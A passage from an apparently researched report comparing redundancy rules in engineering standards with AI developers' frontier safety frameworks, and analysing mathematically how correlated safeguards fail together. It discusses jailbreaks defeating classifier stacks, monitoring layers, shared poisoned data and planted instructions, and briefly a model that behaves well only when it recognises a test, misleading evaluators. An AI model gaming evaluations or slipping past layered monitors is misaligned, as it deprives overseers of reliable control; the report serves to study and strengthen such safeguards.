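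The industrial standard IEC 61508 similarly lets engineers combine two sufficiently independent parts at one level to reach the next level, but they can do this only once, as Microchip's *Rationale* explains. Two level 1 parts can make a level 2 system, for example, but four cannot make a level 3 system.

ISO 26262 leaves most of the checking to the manufacturer. For the highest levels, reviewers must be independent of the department that did the work.

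### The single-failure rule in aviation

Safety regulations for large aeroplanes in Europe and the United States require that a catastrophic failure, such as one that would bring down the aircraft, be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure be able to cause it. They do not set a number of safeguards. The regulators' guidance puts "extremely improbable" at around one in a billion per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added the single-failure wording to its regulation in 2024, when the European rule already included it.

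A designer has to meet both conditions. A system in which one broken part would cause a catastrophe is unacceptable even with excellent reliability data, and adding a second system is not enough if both are likely to fail on the same flight. For less severe outcomes, the rule limits only the probability of failure, to around one in ten million per flight hour for failures classed as hazardous and one in 100,000 for those classed as major.

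European guidance also treats several failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. For example, if two hydraulic lines run side by side past an engine, debris from a burst engine could cut both, so the manufacturer cannot count their loss as two failures. Safety engineers look for such cases by examining what lies close together in each zone of the aircraft, and by tracing the effects of events such as fires and tyre bursts. The regulator, or specialists acting for it, must accept the safety assessment before the design can receive its certificate.

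### Biosafety levels

Biosafety levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the US National Institutes of Health. Each of the four levels combines working practices, safety equipment and building features.

Level 1 is for microbes not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults, and it requires mostly good laboratory habits such as washing hands. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them. Staff handle these in ventilated cabinets, in rooms where air flows inwards and people enter through two sets of self-closing doors. At level 4, for the most dangerous microbes, staff wear suits with their own air supply or work through gloves fixed to sealed cabinets, and the exhaust air passes through two fine filters in a row.

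The manual therefore requires redundancy in particular places, but it has no general rule for how many safeguards each level needs and no general test of whether they are independent. The combinations are based on expert judgement. Each laboratory selects a level by assessing the risks of its own work, usually with oversight from a biosafety committee. The manual is advisory, although federal inspectors check laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens.

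Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, on biosafety levels. Unlike the other schemes in this section, biosafety levels do not specify a number of safeguards.

### Whether safeguards count without independence

Every scheme here that gives credit for redundancy requires the barriers to be independent. Designers who cannot establish independence usually lose the credit. The table includes IEC 62368-1 for comparison.

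| Scheme | Class of harm | Requirement | Independence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62368-1 | Class 3 source, ordinary person | Two safeguards or one reinforced | Supplementary insulation must be "independent", with no general test |
| NASA, space station | Critical; catastrophic | Two safeguards; three safeguards, or an approved minimum-risk design | No single credible cause can remove more than one |
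| Double contingency | Criticality accident | Two unlikely changes before an accident is possible | Analyst must show independence, or the change counts as normal operation |
| LOPA | Set by each company | Enough safeguards to meet the frequency limit | No shared parts or people, or a detailed case for "sufficient" independence |
| ASIL decomposition | ASIL A to D | One part at the full level, or two at reduced levels | Dependent failure analysis; without independence, both keep the full level |
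| Aviation | Catastrophic | Extremely improbable, and never from a single failure | Failures not shown to be independent count as one |
| Biosafety levels | Levels 1 to 4 | A set of practices, equipment and building features | No general test |

These tests can be demanding without measuring how often safeguards fail together. Engineers mostly look for a shared cause and either remove it or explain why it is not credible. Under the process-industry standard quoted in the British fuel storage guidance, the assessment of common causes "may be qualitative or quantitative", so a plant can satisfy it with a reasoned argument. Such an argument does not cover failures the engineers did not think to list.

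## What AI developers' frameworks require at each capability threshold

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe the result their safeguards should achieve, which is a low enough remaining risk. They do not set a number of safeguards at any capability threshold, or require the safeguards against misuse to be independent of one another. Google DeepMind and OpenAI generally make a release depend on achieving this result. Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry, but no longer commits to achieving it regardless of what its competitors do. Chemical companies that use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) also aim at a result, but they express it as a frequency and count only safeguards that are independent enough. The AI developers describe the result in words such as "acceptable", and mostly judge for themselves whether they have achieved it.

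### The versions in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest version Anthropic listed on 2 December. Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found no later version of Google's framework in September.

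Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's model Astra had come close to the framework's top threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that the model had met that threshold and still linked to the 2025 framework. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet Californian and European law, but OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach.

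All three are voluntary documents, and the companies revise them often. Anthropic's has had nine versions in less than three years.

### How a model reaches a threshold

Anthropic has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for models that could sabotage important work, and one for the automation of research. Google has five "critical" levels for severe harm and two lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. OpenAI has a High and a Critical level in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

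The companies test for these abilities, but they do not rely on test results alone. Google runs "early warning evaluations" before it first releases a new model outside the company. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, because a model might otherwise pass the level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google may add safeguards, or it may move the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level.

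A threshold can depend on a forecast. Anthropic counts its research threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI training by nine, a doubled year would multiply it by 81. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the documentation covers a single model, while the filing is about where the company's research is going.

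Engineers who measure the same circuit should agree on its energy class, but careful analysts could disagree about whether progress will double, even after reading the same evidence about Anthropic's research.

### Help with biological or chemical weapons

All three companies have tiers for biological and chemical weapons, which makes this the easiest threshold to compare.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
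|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of weapon | Help that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats |
| Higher tier | Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon | Help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
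| Number of safeguards | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Independence of safeguards | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| What is sufficient | A "strong argument" that users and thieves will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe (recommended to the industry, not an unconditional commitment) | Remaining risk at an "acceptable level" | Risk of severe harm "sufficiently" minimised |
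| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" | Chief executive or a delegate, subject to a board committee |

The companies' tiers do not match exactly. Google's higher tier concerns actors with low to medium resources, so a model that let such people kill on a large scale would reach that tier but might reach only Anthropic's lower one. The companies also measure the help a model gives against different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world that has no generative AI. For its higher threshold, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

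At the lower threshold, Anthropic commits to keeping or improving its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as those it first built for this purpose, and access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers. Anthropic also commissions practice attacks, pays outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, gathers intelligence on threats and secures the model's weights.

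The higher threshold applies to a model that could substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists and so enable a well-funded team to develop a weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, but it does not commit to adding another safeguard between the model and its users. It will also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them early.

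Anthropic's recommendation to the industry is stricter. At the higher threshold, even a well-funded team should be unlikely to reliably bypass the safeguards or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation continuously at the lower threshold, but doesn't guarantee protection against attackers who keep adapting, and it states no such expectation for the higher threshold.

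Both of Google's tiers lead to the same process for a public release. Staff develop "a suite of safeguards", test it, estimate the remaining risk and submit the estimate for approval. The suite "may include" refusal training, monitoring, account suspension, patches for known attacks and user identity checks. The critical tier differs in two ways. Google adds a safety case, which is a written, assessable argument that the risk is acceptable, and recommends a specific level of security to protect the model weights from theft.

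OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, along with strong security for the weights. At the Critical level it also requires safeguards while the model is still in development. The 2025 framework did not specify those safeguards, but it committed OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified them. OpenAI set out safeguards for critical capabilities in *Path to Astra*, on the same page where it announced that a model had reached that level for cyberattacks.

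### Protection against theft

The frameworks have something like a fixed scale only for security. Google and Anthropic take it from the research organisation RAND, which ranks security from level 1 to 5 by the strongest attacker it should withstand. Google recommends "level 2+" at its critical biological threshold. For new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt roughly level 4, which is meant to withstand hacking operations by capable states.

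These levels do not specify how many safeguards are required either. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its list of concrete measures, which Google expects to change. Google's own "2+" level may include background checks, isolated environments for handling untrusted data, and a 24-hour response team.

The choice of security level matters for the other safeguards too, because a single theft of the weights removes several of them. The companies disagree about which thieves to plan for. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security. It reasoned that the biological threat it had in mind requires many people to get an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a single technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request) than through theft. In April 2026 Google raised its recommended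 security specifically to cover insiders.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for jailbreaks, which can spread within hours. But protection against the chosen threat then depends heavily on whether one technique can defeat the classifiers and the model's own refusals at once, which the policy does not require Anthropic to determine.

### Layers without a required number

The companies do use several safeguards, and they have written about their reasons. The closest any of them has come to a count is a plan that Anthropic published in October 2024 for its ASL-3 protections, with "four main layers". Anthropic called the plan non-binding. Each layer was to catch misuse that had got past the ones before it:

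1. Access controls decide which safeguards apply to which customers.
2. Real-time classifiers can stop an answer while the model is writing it.
3. Slower monitoring examines the answers in more depth afterwards.
4. A rapid-response process finds new jailbreaks and patches them.

Under the plan, the layers would rely on some of the same information. Reports of a new jailbreak could reach the fourth layer, the rapid-response process, from the slower monitoring or from outsiders paid to look for jailbreaks. If the monitoring missed an attack, only those outsiders could report it. Anthropic also planned to update the real-time classifiers with data from the monitoring, and that data would not include any kind of attack the monitoring had missed.

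In one version of the third layer, a small model would scan everything and a more capable model would check whatever the small one flagged. This saves a lot of computing, but it is not redundancy in Drouin's sense, where either pump could do the job, because an attack that the small model fails to flag never reaches the large one.

Access controls work differently because a customer who passes the vetting can have some of the other safeguards relaxed. Anthropic described the vetting as a "compensating control", meaning that it takes the place of the safeguards relaxed for that customer. This may be sensible for a vaccine laboratory whose ordinary questions would constantly trigger the classifiers. But if the vetting admits the wrong person, that person faces weaker safeguards than the four layers suggest.

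OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, uses the term defence in depth more loosely, for safeguards applied at different stages of a model's life. During research, the company confines models to sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. When its staff start to use a model, the company tests the model's behaviour and monitors it closely. After public release, it adds protections against misuse. A sandbox used during research does not stop a customer who asks a released model for help with a toxin, so adding up the measures at every stage would overstate how many safeguards apply to that customer.

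In Anthropic's current policy, the word "independent" describes reviewers and auditors and never safeguards. Google's framework has it only in the phrase "model-independent information".

### What counts as sufficient

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees, weighs how capable the model is, how the harm could happen and how well the safeguards work. It also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. Google lists similar factors, including how widely it will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse such models before.

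Both companies therefore let a competitor's conduct affect the standard. Google gives the example of another company's public model that has reached the same capability level with weaker safeguards. Releasing Google's own model is then less likely to add much risk, since anyone with bad intentions could use the other one. This is correct about the risk added by one product, but it also means that the same Google model with the same safeguards could be unacceptable in March and acceptable in June because a competitor released a model in May. If every developer reasoned this way, each could use the others' models to justify releasing its own.

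Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and aims to make safeguards proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Its list of factors includes the likelihood that someone will circumvent, disable or subvert the safeguards, but not the likelihood that several safeguards will fail together. An assessor could, however, treat that as part of the safeguards' effectiveness.

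Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, bases its case about sabotage by misaligned models on eight claims, several of them with verbal probabilities. One claim is that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Another is that, if such misalignment exists, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The two claims work like two barriers in a LOPA calculation, but verbal probabilities can't be multiplied together and compared with a numerical limit.

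The claims may also share a weakness. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could mislead evaluators about both how well it behaves and how reliably the monitoring would catch it misbehaving.

Developers sometimes set themselves measurable targets. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an internal method that finds as many serious jailbreaks of the company's chemical and biological classifiers as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic compared an automated system with the programmes it ran between April and September 2026, and recorded the goal as complete in October. This is a demanding test of how well Anthropic can search for weaknesses, but it covers only the classifiers, so it does not show how often an attack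 that beats them would also get past the other safeguards.

Outside critics have focused on the vagueness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the framework's passages on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

### Who decides, and what happens if the safeguards fall short

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the report is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must both approve it.

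Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report both covers a model past the research threshold and omits so much from its public version that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they publish their criticisms, but they have no veto under the policy.

OpenAI's advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for better safeguards. The company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. Google does not name a person or committee responsible for such decisions. Its governance section is a single paragraph. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, calls it "thin" but is positive about the new tracked levels and the stronger security.

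The largest change in recent years is in what a company does when its safeguards are inadequate. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept that commitment, but the February 2026 rewrite made it conditional. Anthropic now commits to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors in highly capable models, or if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make a strong argument for their own safety. In the second case, it will delay until it matches them.

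Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't apply to IEC 62368-1, because a well-insulated charger protects its owner however other chargers are built. The policy's drawback is that it doesn't commit Anthropic to delay in a close race where some competitors are careless, which may be the most likely situation.

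Anthropic can still choose to stop, and it has done so. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and lists the company's own steps towards them as "voluntary actions".

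Google will not release a model publicly until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. For misuse, including biological weapons, this condition does not apply to internal use or further development. Google may also decide that a security level below the recommended one is adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments.

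OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

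### Four other developers

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which is now SpaceXAI, also published frameworks in 2025. The table describes those editions.

| Company | Tiers | What must be in place | If the safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Moderate, high and critical risk, by how far the model helps someone carry out a catastrophic scenario | Safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate | No release at high risk; development stops at critical risk |
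| Microsoft | Low, medium, high and critical risk | Further review and safeguards before deployment at high or critical risk | Development and deployment pause |
| Amazon | One critical threshold each for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Safeguards that have passed an evaluation | No deployment |
| SpaceXAI | No capability tiers; limits on how the model behaves in tests | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, with filters for biological and chemical weapons | The model does not meet the criterion for deployment |

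None of the four frameworks requires a specific number of safeguards. SpaceXAI's is unusual in limiting the miss rate, the share of harmful cases that a safeguard or a whole stack lets through. The limit applies to the whole system, so the number of safeguards and what they share don't matter if the total miss rate is low enough. This is closer to LOPA than anything in the three larger frameworks. But the limit of one in 20 is generous for questions about weapons, and the company measures the rate on a prepared set of questions, while a real attacker can adapt and keep trying after each failure.

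### The case for requiring an outcome

The developers prefer to specify outcomes partly because of experience. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy defined its safety levels with specific lists of controls. In 2024 the company replaced many of these with requirements for what the controls had to achieve, and in 2026 it stopped defining controls for future levels. It wrote that it had found a specific list "overly rigid".

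Anthropic promised early on to test its models with a safety buffer, so that the tests would warn of dangerous abilities well before a model six times larger acquired them. A year later, it reported that it had not explicitly designed the tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence. It therefore had no reliable way to check whether it was keeping its promise. Anthropic also dropped its requirement to use predefined tests, because such tests can miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

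Similarly, Google says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models more advanced than today's, so it may choose them when a model reaches the threshold, based on the threats at that time. It also tailors safeguards to each use. A service for a few hundred vetted scientists and a free public app create different risks, and requiring the same safeguards for both would probably be too strict for one or too weak for the other. Safeguards also cost money. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A company that had to add a second monitor to meet a required number of safeguards might get more protection by spending the same amount on the first.

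An outcome requirement can also be stricter than a required number of safeguards. A developer could satisfy a rule for two safeguards with two classifiers trained on the same examples, which might well miss the same attacks. Under an outcome requirement, the developer would still have to show that the two together reduce the risk enough. To show this honestly, the developer would have to account for what the classifiers have in common, and could not release the model otherwise.

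Much therefore depends on who examines the argument and against what standard. The aviation rule also specifies an outcome, but it comes with a numerical limit, a regulator who can refuse the certificate, and a separate rule about single failures. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic describe the outcome they want without a figure and have no rule about single failures. Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are good enough. Until they do, disputes over whether a stack of safeguards is adequate will resemble those that led chemical engineers to invent LOPA.

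The companies' reasons for flexibility justify less flexibility than the companies claim. It is hard to say in 2026 which classifiers a developer will need in 2028, but it is much easier to require the developer to report how often an attack that defeats one of its safeguards also defeats the next, whatever safeguards it chooses. Such a rule would name no particular technology, so new technology would not make it obsolete.

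### How independent raters scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. The raters calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion. A company could therefore improve a good deal by copying its competitors, but it would still fall far short of the raters' standard.

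Almost every company had the same main gaps: it did not state in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, specify capability thresholds at which it would pause development, or search systematically for risks nobody had yet thought of. The first gap is the most relevant to safeguards, because outsiders have little to check when a company must achieve an outcome but hasn't stated its risk tolerance.

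The percentages measure the quality of the written frameworks, which may not match how well a company protects its models in practice. They also depend on the raters' criteria, which favour practices from older industries. A developer who thinks those practices fit AI badly would dispute the low marks. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and Google published a new edition of its own in April 2026, both after the assessment, so the scores do not describe the versions now in force.

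### What laws and accords add

The European Union's Code of Practice, California's Senate Bill 53 and the White House Accord of September 2026 do not specify how many safeguards are needed or require them to be independent.

The European code comes closest to addressing independent safeguards. Companies that sign it agree to use safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks or attempts to retrain the model. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty about the model's abilities and how well the safeguards work. A company could make this margin wide enough to cover the chance that its safeguards fail together, but the code does not require it to estimate that chance. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must take steps such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it, which is a firmer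 requirement than Anthropic's present commitments.

California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company applies safeguards, how it reviews before deployment whether they are adequate, and how it uses outside assessors. A developer that promised two independent safeguards against biological weapons would have to provide them, and the state can seek penalties of up to a million dollars for a violation. The law may also discourage such promises, since a developer that writes only "appropriate safeguards" takes on less legal risk.

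The White House Accord is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could require auditors to check whether a company's safeguards fail together. None of the three developers' frameworks defines independence, so for now an auditor would have to supply a definition to make that check.

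## What probability theory says about stacking safeguards

Two independent safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful cases together miss 1%, because the second catches nine-tenths of what gets past the first. LOPA relies on the same multiplication, which makes stacking look like a very easy way to reduce risk. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail on the same occasions.

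### Correlated misses

Real stacks usually fall somewhere between these extremes. For two safeguards that examine the same input, the correlation φ (phi) measures where. It is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, the share of cases that both miss is exactly the following, as Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, explain:

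Joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the joint miss rate if the safeguards were independent, and the second adjusts for correlation. For two safeguards that each miss 10%, the square root is 0.09. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured a median φ of 0.43 between pairs of language models that judged the actions of AI agents. At that value the second term is 0.43 × 0.09, or 0.0387, and the joint miss rate rises from 1% to about 4.9%.

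The second safeguard stops 90% of harmful cases when tested alone, but only about half of those the first one misses. That still makes it worth having. Yang proposes converting a joint miss rate into the number of equally good independent safeguards that would produce it. By that measure, this pair is equivalent to about 1.3 independent safeguards.

Correlation between safeguards has one advantage: fewer false alarms. Two safeguards that each wrongly block 5% of harmless requests will together block 9.75% if they are independent, but only 5% if they always make the same mistakes. A developer who makes safeguards more different may therefore block more requests from legitimate users.

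A safeguard can also be useless even when φ is modest. Suppose one safeguard misses 1% of cases, and a second misses 10%, including all the cases the first misses. The second adds no protection, yet φ is only 0.30, because φ can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal. Yang therefore reports φ alongside the highest value it could take for that pair.

The formula assumes that both safeguards receive the same input. Deployed safeguards often run in sequence, and one that rewrites a prompt changes the next one's input. The formula also covers only two safeguards, and in a larger stack, checking that every pair is independent is not enough to justify multiplying all the miss rates. For example, safeguard A might miss when one coin lands heads, B when a second coin lands heads, and C when the coins match. Any two of them are independent. But the coins match whenever both land heads, so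 all three safeguards miss a quarter of the time, while multiplying their miss rates gives an eighth.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often describe shared failures with the beta factor, β, the share of a safeguard's failures whose cause also defeats the other safeguards. IEC 61508 suggests this model and a method for estimating β in electronic systems.

Suppose each safeguard fails 1% of the time and β is 0.1. The common cause then defeats both safeguards 0.1% of the time. Each also fails for its own reasons 0.9% of the time, and these failures coincide only 0.0081% of the time. In total, both safeguards fail together about 0.11% of the time, roughly eleven times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their failure rates.

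| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10007% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1000007% |

Adding more safeguards exposed to the same cause cannot reduce the figure below 0.1%, but halving β reduces it to 0.059% with only two safeguards. If two pumps share a power supply, giving one its own supply may therefore be better than buying a third pump.

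The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause defeats every safeguard, but some causes would defeat only two of four. American nuclear analysts mostly use versions with more parameters, which they estimate from failure records and update periodically. A developer with a new kind of AI safeguard has no such records, so its first estimate of β would be largely a guess.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

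Safeguards can fail together even if they share no parts and no outside event strikes them both. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a study of a technique in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes a majority vote among the results. Supporters of the technique hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes.

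In the model, chance enters twice. The programs are a random sample of those that programmers might write, and the input is a random draw from those that occur in use. Each input has a difficulty, which is the proportion of all those possible programs that would get it wrong. If the difficulty of an input is 0.3, two randomly chosen programs both fail on it with probability 0.3 × 0.3. Averaging over all the inputs gives:

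Probability that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another, and it can't be negative. It is zero, and the programs fail independently on average, only if practically every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. One coin landing tails is slight evidence for the second condition, just as one program failing is evidence that the input is hard.

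The effect can be much larger when most inputs are easy. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible inputs. No program fails on the most common input, which makes up 99% of use. On each of the other four, a randomly chosen program has a probability of failure between 0.1 and 0.7. Overall, a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, and two fail together 0.37% of the time. Multiplying the two programs' failure rates gives 0.0034%, which is about 110 times too low.

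The same reasoning could account for a φ of 0.43 between two AI safeguards. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests are especially difficult to catch, and each safeguard misses 69% of those and 3.4% of the rest. Each then misses 10% overall, and about 4.9% get past both, even if different people built the safeguards from different data. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that the safeguards share a flaw, and keeping the teams apart may not reduce it.

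Eckhardt and Lee also calculated the effect on majority voting. They had no data on the spread of difficulties, so they assumed one they thought reasonable. A single program failed about twice in 10,000 runs. Majority voting among five programs cut that rate about a hundredfold, but would have cut it more than a hundred-thousandfold if failures were independent. Getting the rate below one in a billion took seventeen programs, compared with five if failures were independent.

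The result is about averages, so it does not rule out a particular pair of programs that fail on entirely different inputs. But nobody can work out in advance which pairs those are, because estimating the difficulty of even one input would require many separately written programs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that a company with two programs that each fail once in a thousand cannot claim a failure rate of one in a million without measuring the two together. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs found more joint failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently, as did its repetition with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026).

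### Deliberate diversity

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in the same way, so that the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or tests. Each method then has its own set of difficulties:

Probability that both fail = (average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

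The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. A pair with negative covariance does better than two independent programs.

Suppose half of all harmful requests are in plain language and half are in slang. Filter A misses 2% of the plain requests and 18% of the slang, and filter B does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but together they miss only 0.36%, well below the 1% expected from independent filters. Two separately built filters that both had A's miss rates would together miss 1.64%.

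Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application, and suggested that it might remain "an interesting mathematical curiosity". Mixing methods can still help when the covariance is positive, because different methods will on average share fewer difficulties than two uses of the same method. If a company needs five versions and has three equally good methods, then in theory splitting the versions two, two and one is better than splitting them three, one and one.

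However, two different filters can do worse than two of the same type. Suppose filter B missed 50% of the plain requests and 30% of the slang. B would still be weakest on plain requests, where A is strongest, but A and B together would miss 3.2% of requests, about twice as many as two filters of type A. Mixing methods can also make a system less reliable if it needs a majority of its components to be right. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) notes that experimental evidence on deliberate diversity is scarce, particularly for large numbers of programs.

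### What AI models have in common

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies this theory to AI models that write software and AI models that check it. Some situations make the builder more likely to introduce a flaw, and some make the checker more likely to miss it. The probability that a flaw gets past both is:

Escape rate = (average rate of introducing flaws) × (average rate of missing them) + covariance of the two

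Difficult problems alone could make the covariance positive, but a common origin may increase it. If a model tends to write a certain flaw, it probably treats that pattern as normal, so a related model is less likely to flag it. The paper divides what the two can share into six kinds:

| What they share | Likely effect | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The same idea of what looks normal, and exposure to the same poisoned data | Disclose how far the data overlap, and plant traceable examples in public sources |
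| Ancestry, such as the same base model | Very similar errors, and attacks that work on both | Compare their mistakes on examples with known flaws |
| Training procedure and vendor | Favouring each other's work, and the same habits of refusal | Compare vendors, and hide which model wrote what |
| Tools and context, such as instructions and search sources | The same configuration error or planted instruction affects both | Audit the configurations and plant test instructions |
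| Method of checking | A checker that learned from data may share the blind spots of a builder that did too | Establish which kinds of flaw fixed rules or proofs would cover |
| What the work is checked against | Mistakes in the specification pass every check against it | Have the person responsible for the requirement review it |

Changing vendors removes only some of these dependencies, because models from different companies are typically trained on much of the same public data. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Two companies could meet all three conditions and still miss the same faults if they license the same model.

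Independence is therefore a property of a particular builder and checker together, so the same checker may be independent of one builder and closely correlated with another. Even a human reviewer loses some independence by reading the model's verdict before forming an opinion.

The paper proposes dividing the observed escape rate by the rate you get by multiplying the two safeguards' separate failure rates. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates that the two tend to fail together. Suppose a checker misses 20% of flaws planted by someone else but 50% of flaws the builder introduced. The ratio is then 2.5, meaning 2.5 times as many flaws get past the pair as the separate rates predict. The paper's broader claim, that related models fail together across writing, defending and testing software, is still a hypothesis because nobody has measured all three roles together.

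### Alignment techniques and their shared failure modes

Dung and Mai ask a similar question about seven techniques for making AI models behave as people intend:

- **Human ratings:** people rate the model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
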